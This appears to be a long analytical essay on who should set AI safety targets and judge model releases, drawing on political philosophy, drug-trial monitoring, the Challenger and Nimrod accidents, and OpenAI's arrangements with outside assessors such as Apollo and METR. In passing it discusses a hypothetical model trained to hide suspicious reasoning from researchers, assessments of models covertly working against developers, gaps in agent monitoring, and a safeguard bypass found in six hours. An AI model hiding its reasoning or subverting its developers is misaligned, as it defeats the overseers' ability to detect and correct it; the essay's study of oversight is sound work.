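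The philosopher Jason Brennan gives the strongest reply to Estlund, in an article that Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses. Brennan argues that incompetence disqualifies people from exercising power over others, not that expertise entitles anyone to rule. On this view, a legislature that can't tell a refusal test from a hacking test would have a poor claim to approve Heron, and so would a chief executive who hadn't read the results. This is a good argument for requiring decision-makers to understand what they decide, but it does not show who should replace the people it disqualifies.

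Anne Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends giving power to institutions with expertise in a non-political field when that field becomes politically important. She argues that they solve urgent problems better than ordinary democratic procedures do. A safety regulator would be close to this kind of institution. Jeffrey takes seriously the objection that this arrangement excludes citizens. If an elected legislature creates the institution and can abolish it, the experts' power no longer depends on their expertise alone, which answers much of Estlund's objection.

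*Authority and Expertise* suggests a test that does not depend on what citizens would accept. An expert's authority has to make up for some weakness in the people who obey, and it fails if obeying leaves them with much the same problem. A minister who can't judge Heron may be just as unable to judge which of two disagreeing researchers to believe. In that case, giving either researcher the power to decide would help the minister very little.

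### Teachers, officials and politicians

Max Weber distinguished the work of theorists and decision-makers by the duties of each occupation. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, he said that professors should not preach politics to their classes. Students have to attend for the sake of their careers and sit in silence, so they cannot answer back. He said a professor who wants to change society should speak in public, where people can reply.

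Weber thought teachers should make students face facts that are awkward for the students' own party, and explain that anyone who wants a certain end must accept certain means and side effects. The student then decides whether the end is worth them. Wilson (2025) makes a similar point about government in *The marketplace of ideas*, arguing that scientific knowledge is descriptive and gives policymakers new means of getting what they want.

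In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber contrasted people who follow their convictions and leave the results to God with people who answer for the foreseeable results of what they do. He thought politicians must take responsibility for results because they use force, although he admired those who at some point refuse to go further. He also thought civil servants should object to an order they think mistaken and, if their superior insists, carry it out as though they agreed with it, whereas a political leader cannot pass responsibility to anyone else.

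Heron's pass mark for refusals is that at most one attacker in 100 gets through. A Weberian researcher would tell the chief executive that checking this takes about 300 staged attacks, and would say how long they would delay the release. The chief executive could not later say that the safety team had approved the release. As written, OpenAI's procedure matches this, since leadership accepts the residual risk.

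Weber's ban on preaching depends on the audience being captive. Executives can interrupt a researcher, argue and reject the advice, so the ban gives little reason to keep recommendations out of a memo to them. It is more relevant to a researcher who trains journalists or officials with no other source of information. The political scientist Roger Pielke has since distinguished several roles for scientific advisers, including one who argues for a single policy. Because of inductive risk, even a memo with no recommendation contains some value judgements.

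The duty Weber gives civil servants is harder to accept. An engineer who believes that a release may kill thousands would fulfil it by objecting once and then helping with the release. Few people would call that honourable after the crimes that obedient officials committed later in the twentieth century.

### Truth and consequences in policy work

The philosopher Dan Brock learned what policy work demands when he joined the staff of a US presidential commission on medical ethics, which ran from 1978 to 1983. Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2023), in *Truth and consequences*, retell his account of a report on withdrawing life support. Many commissioners believed that killing is much worse than letting someone die, and that withdrawing life support only lets the patient die. Brock agreed that doctors may sometimes withdraw it, but thought the commissioners' reasons were unsound. If he persuaded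 them of this, they might keep their view of killing and conclude that doctors must never withdraw life support, which he thought would harm patients.

Brock argued that academic philosophers should follow an argument wherever it leads, whereas policymakers must care first about the effects of policy on the public. He thought a philosopher in government should put those effects first when the two duties conflict. But this means letting bad arguments pass and "packaging" proposals to please those in power, which Brock admitted could involve playing "fast and loose with the truth" and taking "manipulative attitudes towards others". He concluded that philosophers should make only short visits to government and keep their main job in a university.

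A safety researcher could easily face the same choice. Suppose executives plan to delay Heron's release because they have misread a graph. The researcher also favours a delay, but for a reason the executives would find less persuasive. If the researcher corrects the mistake, the executives might release Heron early.

Frances Kamm, another philosopher, thinks advisers on commissions are mainly educators, who owe the members the truth, including the problems with the members' own views, even if the policy turns out worse. Kamm's adviser would correct the graph. Mitchell and colleagues don't go as far, but they argue that Brock has too narrow an idea of good consequences. They say a commission also exists to improve public reasoning, so one that rewards manipulation is working badly, and philosophers should try to change such a process before adapting to it or leaving. They also think most policy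 work is less dramatic than Brock's example and gives advisers time to do this.

The researcher also has practical reasons to correct the graph. The executives will probably misread the next one in the same way. If they discover that the researcher kept quiet, they will trust later warnings less, including those about dangers only the researcher has noticed.

Brock's view gets some support from Mitchell and colleagues, who accept that a high-pressure case may occasionally force an adviser to compromise. Such cases may matter more in AI than in medical ethics if a company has to decide within days what to do about a model that could kill thousands. But an adviser who misleads the decision-maker also prevents anyone from catching the adviser's own mistakes.

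Another reason Brock's remedy would suit AI badly is that much of the evidence about unreleased models is inside the companies, and a visiting academic may not stay long enough to understand it. Wilson wrote in *Philosophy & Public Policy* during the COVID-19 pandemic that he had gained respect for thinking that is merely good enough, because governments were going to decide within days or weeks anyway. Mitchell and colleagues want applied philosophers to be both insiders and outsiders, who know a practice well but aren't bound by its aims. Outside assessors with long-term access to a company's models come close to this.

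The same article gives a reason for anyone who defines "safe" to stay involved. Economic models can change the markets they describe, because traders read them and act differently. A published safety test can similarly change the AI models it measures. It might predict real behaviour well until companies start training their models to pass it, so whoever designed the test needs to keep checking that it still works.

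### Comparing options without an ideal

Advice can also fail because it starts too far from the current situation. In *Conclusion*, Wolff warns that a philosophical theory applied to policy unmodified is unlikely to be adopted, and gives Peter Singer's claim that all animals are equal as an example. Wolff advises philosophers directly involved in policymaking to ask what would be best "starting from here", and to treat changing people's values as a longer-term project.

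The economist Amartya Sen went further in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) and argued that practical choices do not need an ideal. A person can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Campaigners against slavery did not need a theory of the perfectly just society to know that abolition would be an improvement. Knowing the ideal may not even help a person compare the options. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

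A safety target is less demanding than Sen's ideal, since Heron could meet it without being as safe as possible. His argument still applies to a researcher who only reports whether a model meets the target. If both available versions of Heron fail, the chief executive also needs to know which is less dangerous. But a ranking can't replace the target, because the least dangerous version may still be too dangerous to release.

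John Simmons, a political philosopher, replied to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that it matters less which of two lower peaks is higher if only one of them is on the way to the summit. Reformers who always take the biggest available improvement may reach a point from which they can't go further. Suppose Heron's makers could improve its test scores by training it not to write down suspicious reasoning. If Heron learned to hide the reasoning instead of giving it up, the scores would rise, but researchers would lose a way of finding out what it was doing. A comparison of scores would favour the training, and only someone with an idea of what they eventually needed to verify would see that it blocked further progress.

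In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus argued that people can judge societies similar to their own fairly well, but that their judgements become unreliable as the differences grow. Those who pursue a distant ideal may therefore give up an improvement they are sure of for one they cannot judge reliably.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the dispute. Suppose Heron scores 5 for safety. Better monitoring would certainly raise this to 6. A complete redesign would raise it to 10 with probability p, and otherwise lower it to 3. The redesign has the higher expected score if 10p + 3(1 − p) > 6, which means p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Simmons would warn against ignoring the possible 10. Gaus would argue that nobody knows p, or whether the redesigned model would deserve a 10, because it would be unlike any existing model.

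Their disagreement matters most for long-term plans. For next week's release, comparing the available options, as Sen suggests, is usually enough, provided somebody checks whether the safest option now would make later models harder to understand or control. A researcher who defines "safe" for models that don't exist yet should expect to revise the definition.

### The theorem of the second best

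Economics has a result similar to Sen's wine example. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition for an ideal result cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally not the best choice. In an ideal market, for example, train and bus fares both equal the cost of carrying one more passenger. If a monopoly overcharges for trains and nobody can stop it, bus fares set at cost will draw too many people off the trains, so the best bus fare is somewhat above cost. Meeting more of the ideal conditions also does not always give a better result than meeting fewer.

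Suppose that releasing Heron safely would ideally require the company to check users' identities, publish every trick that gets past its safeguards, and repair each weakness within a day. Suppose also that identity checks reduce the number of attackers with access from 100 to 20. Publishing the tricks helps if repairs are fast, because outside researchers study them and report similar ones. If repairs are slow, attackers use the published tricks.

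| Conditions met | Attackers with access | Share who succeed | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Identity checks and fast repair | 20 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Identity checks only | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Identity checks and publication | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| None | 100 | 5% | 5 |

If the company cannot repair weaknesses quickly, it should check identities and keep the tricks secret. If it also published the tricks, it would meet two of the three conditions instead of one, but successful attacks would rise from 1 to 10 a year, which is worse than if it met none of the conditions.

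An assessor who counted the conditions met would prefer the more dangerous arrangement. Any scorecard could have this weakness, including SaferAI's 65-criterion review of safety frameworks, because a developer could gain points for a measure that only works alongside another the developer lacks. But the theorem doesn't show that partial improvements are usually harmful. In this example, identity checks cut attacks by four-fifths whatever else the company does. Researchers who write a safety target should say which requirements depend on each other and what to do if one proves impossible. Otherwise, whoever makes the release decision may drop the impossible requirement and keep the rest.

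### Saunders's principles for high-risk decisions

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning. In 2024 he published eight principles for people who build dangerous technology in a race. He had started thinking about them when OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, which did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and others argued that OpenAI should promise not to release High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk, and the company made that promise. He remained uneasy that the chief executive had the main say in whether a model was safe enough.

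His principles are:

1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority for a decision that circumstances allow.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. Have an exit strategy when racing.
4. Keep accurate information about the race.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for the opponent to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try alternatives to racing.
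7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you cannot uphold your own principles.

The first and seventh put Walzer's and Estlund's concerns into practical form. One reader objected that a developer answerable to a very broad public can follow only very simple moral principles, and preferred a small, trusted group that examines decisions closely and lets the public see how it does so. Saunders admitted that he might have been too idealistic, but asked whether companies were trying to involve more people at all. A group like the one the reader proposed may be as much as a company can arrange by itself, though Estlund would still ask who chose its members.

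The second principle compares acting with not acting, so it can be applied without a complete definition of safety. Saunders suggested at first that benefits might have to be ten times the costs. A reader replied that this would probably cripple many careful developers, and Saunders moved towards requiring something like a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm. The revised rule ignores the size of the possible loss. A release with a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 5% chance of losing 100 would pass, although its expected result is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and the original ratio would have ruled it out.

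Saunders chose principles over case-by-case calculation because he thought that people in a race miscalculate and that the people around them influence their judgement. He imagined himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project. He hoped he would have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb, or signed Leo Szilárd's petition asking the United States to publicly offer Japan surrender terms before using the bomb.

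He told those in charge at OpenAI what he thought should change, felt ignored, and left. He had planned to leave quietly, but under the company's exit agreements, departing staff could lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticised it. Kant held that an adviser must be free to speak in public, and these agreements discouraged that. Saunders pointed out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then used such an agreement to stop them from telling the public or the government why. OpenAI began to withdraw the terms after they became public.

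## Whether the same people should set targets and judge releases

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose independence Saunders worried about, helps set the company's safety targets and also judges models against them. OpenAI could give these jobs to separate groups. Older fields have tried several ways of dividing the work, and their experience suggests that the number of people who share it matters less than whether they are also responsible for meeting the schedule.

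### What the author of a target knows

Someone who wrote a target knows what it leaves out. Heron passes if at most one attacker in 100 gets past its refusals, a target that assumes refusals and monitoring fail independently. Suppose testers discover that everyone who gets past the refusals also escapes the monitoring. Heron could still pass, but the risk would be 20 times the level the company meant to allow. The person who wrote the target would see the problem at once, but someone else might look at the score and approve the release.

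The person who sets a safety target could write down the assumptions behind it for whoever judges the release. US federal rules require anyone applying to run a nuclear reactor to explain the reasons for its operating limits. This helps only with assumptions that the person setting the target noticed making.

Experience of releases also improves targets. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding the problems and strengthening the safeguards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in October 2026 that he regretted helping to spread the idea. As quoted by thezvi, he still thinks developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but he objects to shipping products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping and not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a great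 success, and that if it has now shown that further scaling is too dangerous, that is also a lesson.

But people can learn from releases without approving them. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond to each recommendation. An AI company could set up a similar system by sending its incident reports to the people who write its safety targets and requiring them to respond.

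The third argument for combining the roles is that someone who does both jobs has to answer to the laboratory for the delay a bad target causes. An official who never judges a release could demand 3,000 staged attacks on Heron instead of 300 without having to explain the delay to a laboratory waiting to use it.

This would make targets less careless, but a company employee feels some losses much more than others. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of the company's shares. A month's delay would certainly reduce their value by 2%, or $40,000. Releasing the model now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, an expected loss of $2,000. The researcher's financial interest therefore favours release by 20 to one. If the disaster would also do $50 billion of damage to other people, their expected loss is $50 million, which the researcher's financial interest doesn't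 include.

### Why the author may judge it badly

People tend to defend standards they have set and decisions they have made. In a 1997 study of 132 Californian banks over nine years, Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off when senior managers left. The managers who had made the loans seem to have kept hoping that borrowers would pay. But new managers have their own reason to write off loans, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors. The study therefore does not show which group judged the loans better.

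Heron's author might similarly decide that a successful attack used an unrealistic method. A stranger could instead waive a requirement without understanding its purpose. Separating the roles keeps the author's pride out of the release decision, but makes a mistake from ignorance more likely.

Employers also reward launches. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, with much of the growth in the five weeks after it released GPT-5.6, according to unnamed people cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, said when he resigned in 2024 that the company had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, 2024). ITPro reported that California's attorney general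 sued the company in November 2026 over a claim, not yet tested in court, that its culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

Dividing the work between two employees does little about this, because both depend on the same company for pay and promotion. An outside employer, or a manager inside the company who isn't responsible for a launch, would help more.

Technical skill is also a poor guide to whether someone can judge a whole release. A tester who stages hundreds of attacks on a model learns within hours or days which ones worked, but sees only a few releases a year and rarely finds out what would have happened without those releases. The objection is a good reason to limit researchers' authority to the part of the decision they have tested, but it does not disqualify someone who set a target from judging whether a model meets it.

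### How drug trials divide the work

Drug companies have a strong motive to interpret trial results generously, so they set the standard for judging them before they see any. The company paying for a trial, called the sponsor, writes a protocol that includes rules for stopping early. A data monitoring committee, usually doctors and a statistician with no stake in the drug, then examines the results at intervals. The sponsor and the doctors treating the patients normally do not see how each treatment group is doing. The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides.

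The rules have to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a committee looked five times, and stopped whenever a difference between the groups had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of appearing to make a difference. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and relax as patients accumulate. With five equally spaced looks, the committee considers stopping at look k if

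z ≥ 2.04 × √(5/k)

where z is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance. The table applies this to an invented trial with 2,000 patients on the drug and 2,000 on a placebo, where a tenth of the placebo group dies.

| Look | Patients per group so far | Boundary for z | Chance of so large a difference if the drug does nothing | Deaths on placebo | Most deaths on the drug that would justify stopping |
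|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 40 | 9 |
| 2 | 800 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 80 | 45 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 120 | 84 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 160 | 123 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 200 | 162 |

The committee can decide to continue past a boundary, for example to learn about side effects, but nobody can move the boundary after seeing the results without others noticing.

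Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart disease, shows that the arrangement can overcome a strong commercial interest. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug. In late 2006 the trial's monitoring committee found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group, a difference that crossed a boundary set in advance for deaths. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so within days. Pfizer would have faced regulators and lawsuits if it had continued, so it had a stronger reason to follow the committee's advice than an AI company usually has to follow its advisory group's.

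AI testing also differs from a drug trial because testers look for dangers nobody has named, in a model that changes between tests, but in both cases repeated testing raises the chance of passing by luck. Heron passes if 300 staged attacks all fail. If 1 in 100 such attacks would truly succeed, Heron has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company makes a trivial change after each failed test and tries again, up to five tests in total, that chance rises to 22%. A protocol written in advance could limit the number of tests or require more attacks after each failed one.

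### The engineers' advice before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The overnight forecast was well below freezing, and the engineers feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing quickly enough. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when hot gas had leaked past a seal.

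Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers took a break from the conference call, and one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, and the engineers who had objected had no vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

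The engineers were right, but they presented their evidence badly. Their charts showed damaged seals from both a cold launch and a warm one but left out the flights with no damage, which let NASA reply that temperature made little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted all the flights and found damage on all four launches below 65°F, compared with three of twenty at 66°F or above.

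Mulloy had a point about timing. A temperature limit proposed the night before a launch looks like an excuse, and NASA would have found it harder to dismiss a limit that engineers had agreed on months earlier. The officials with final authority over the launch also never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected, because Thiokol's managers had changed the recommendation first.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the trouble had begun years before that evening. Engineers and managers had repeatedly found damaged O-rings after flights, judged the damage acceptable and flown again, so each decision relaxed the standard for the next. On her account, the same people set the standard and judged launches against it, and neither the engineers nor the managers thought they were breaking a rule.

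After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigation board proposed giving both jobs to an independent technical authority. It would write the safety requirements, decide every exception to them and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, but would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This arrangement keeps the benefits of combining the roles while removing the pressure that distorted them at Thiokol.

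### What happened to OpenAI's safety staff

David Robinson came close to both setting safety targets and judging releases at OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases, but the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership judged the releases. He resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* in early October 2026. In passages that Mint quotes, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and is not careful enough.

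Robinson said that AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that researchers need new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. NDTV Profit reported that he also criticised iterative deployment because it allows failures, which could become more serious as models improve. Joshua Achiam, until recently OpenAI's chief futurist, said the core of the critique was correct.

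OpenAI replied that it was "making sure our models don't become more capable than we can safely manage". It said it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra. It also cited its work with outside evaluators and its closer monitoring during training.

Robinson's account supports arguments both for and against combining the roles. Working on 12 releases convinced him that the company's main problem was its culture, which he could not have learned by drafting rules. But his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for larger changes, according to Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which cites Business Insider. People who do both jobs need some protected time away from launches to use what they learn.

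The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

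OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each area all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that OpenAI and the Financial Times agree about this arrangement and that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report. They disagree about whether people organised this way are still a team. Specialists in one area can easily set its thresholds and also test against them, but Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would still have to add up the risks across areas.

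The dismissal of three safety researchers a few weeks later is harder to interpret. On 1 October OpenAI said that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had mishandled sensitive information, partly in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). The three wrote an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, warning that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was discouraging staff from speaking openly about safety.

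Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter described Balesni as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

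OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe the breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, employees now have a reason to hesitate before answering an outside assessor's awkward questions.

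### Four remedies

Companies and regulators have four main ways to stop people from approving their own work or ignoring a warning.

| Remedy | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with published reasons | Leaders quietly ignoring or altering advice | Leaders openly rejecting it |
| A veto | A release that its holder considers unsafe | Harm before release, or the company replacing the holder |
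| A safety case judged by someone other than its author | Authors approving their own arguments | Author and judge overlooking the same danger |
| Outside assessors | A company misreporting its own tests | Harm in areas the assessors cannot see, or a release they advise against |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked panels of outside experts to vote in public on some drugs and medical devices before it makes its own decision. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA departed from the panel's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the panel. It departed more often when the panel was divided.

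A later study of drugs alone, covering 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA approved 97% of the new drugs its panels supported and about a third of those they opposed. Neither study shows how much influence the panels had. The FDA and its advisers see much the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the FDA ignored the votes.

When the FDA does overrule a panel, others can react. In November 2020, none of the 11 panel members accepted that the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, showed that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the next year because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, and three panel members resigned. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, then largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Making the disagreement public did not stop the approval, but it helped others limit its effect. OpenAI's framework does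 not appear to require its leaders to publish their reasons when they reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

A veto would have let Thiokol's engineers stop Challenger. Its main drawback is that people will blame the holder for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits lost to a delay, so the holder may become too cautious. Adding more holders makes wrongly blocking a safe model more likely. If five reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, there is a 23% chance that at least one will block it. A veto over releases also doesn't prevent harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. If the company can dismiss the holder, its leaders still make the final decision.

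A safety case makes the reasoning behind a judgement easier to challenge. Heron's makers would first claim that it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack. They would then divide this into smaller claims about the number of attackers, the refusals and the monitoring, and give evidence for each. The judge could reject one claim, such as that refusals and monitoring fail independently, without disputing the rest.

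Britain adopted this method for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators submit safety cases to a regulator, and that responsibility for safety regulation move out of the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production.

Independent review of a safety case helps only if the reviewer is careful. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although its safety case was only a year or two old. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the review of the accident, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, supported the case anyway. Haddon-Cave thought everyone involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft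 that had flown for decades was safe.

Anthropic tried a version of this in October 2025, when it published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR and a team at Anthropic that had not written the report reviewed it. They agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument, which is more useful to a decision-maker than approval alone.

### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

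An outside assessor is more independent than a colleague but usually sees less. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside assessors add protection against "self-confirmation". In September 2026 Anthropic promised to have independent evaluators inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced four agreements for a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

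| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
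| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Apollo's work resembles a safety case with four claims: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose Apollo starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is subversive, then finds no sign of it. If its methods would catch 90% of subversive models, that chance should fall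 to about 1%. If they would catch only 30%, it should still be about 7%.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

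These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

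Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI must approve many of the assessors' team members and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI can reasonably guard secrets that could help rivals or hackers, but that does not justify choosing who assesses it, since assessors could sign the same confidentiality agreements as staff.

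The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving the promised access and had read the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access. According to Chen, the assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, monitors and staff contacts, and Apollo can ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly named a request that OpenAI refused. A Nightingale memo predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

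An inconclusive report could still be useful if OpenAI treated it as a failure to show that the model was safe. If the company released the model anyway and said only that outsiders had found no subversion, the assessment would leave the public less informed.

Payment is another possible source of pressure. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI paid assessors or subsidised their computing costs and never linked payment to results, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. An assessor who is paid regardless of the results may still want another contract. OpenAI does not appear to have published what it pays under the new agreements, although its protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation,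 a business with a stated public purpose, in January 2026. Goodfire reportedly turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. A fund that all developers paid into but did not run would make assessors less financially dependent on the companies they examine.

The assessors have produced few results under the November agreements, but earlier work gives some idea of what to expect. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its products, but the researchers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed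 from it (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find faults that a company has missed, but weak evidence that the public will learn about them in time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. The delay is sensible for security flaws, since attackers also read reports, but if the model is already in use, its users bear the risk in the meantime.

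Outsiders also need to test models both with and without their safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that companies should publish results for both versions. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still do great harm if someone stole it and removed the refusals, while a model with no dangerous abilities may be harmless even if it refuses nothing. Bowen and colleagues found that independent testers had mostly seen only the version with safeguards.

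Even testers who are given the right version of a model may not get to test the final one. The UK's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and took six hours to find a general method of getting past its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and that OpenAI had no obligation to heed the institute. A company could promise not to release a model until the assessor has tested the final version. Obliging the company to heed the assessor would require a law, or a veto that the company could not withdraw.

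None of the four November assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also receive information about how test results affect release decisions.

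## Advice that rests on forecasts no one can check in time

Advice on release depends on forecasts, such as how many people will try to use Heron for an attack next year and how often they would succeed. An outside assessor can check a company's tests of Heron's refusals by repeating them, but no test can show whether these forecasts are right. The company usually has to decide before anyone knows.

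### Why people cannot check some forecasts

There are five common reasons, and several can apply to the same forecast.

| Reason | Example | What people can check instead |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome comes after the decision | By 2030 a model will be able to design a new virus without help | Whether models reach earlier milestones on time |
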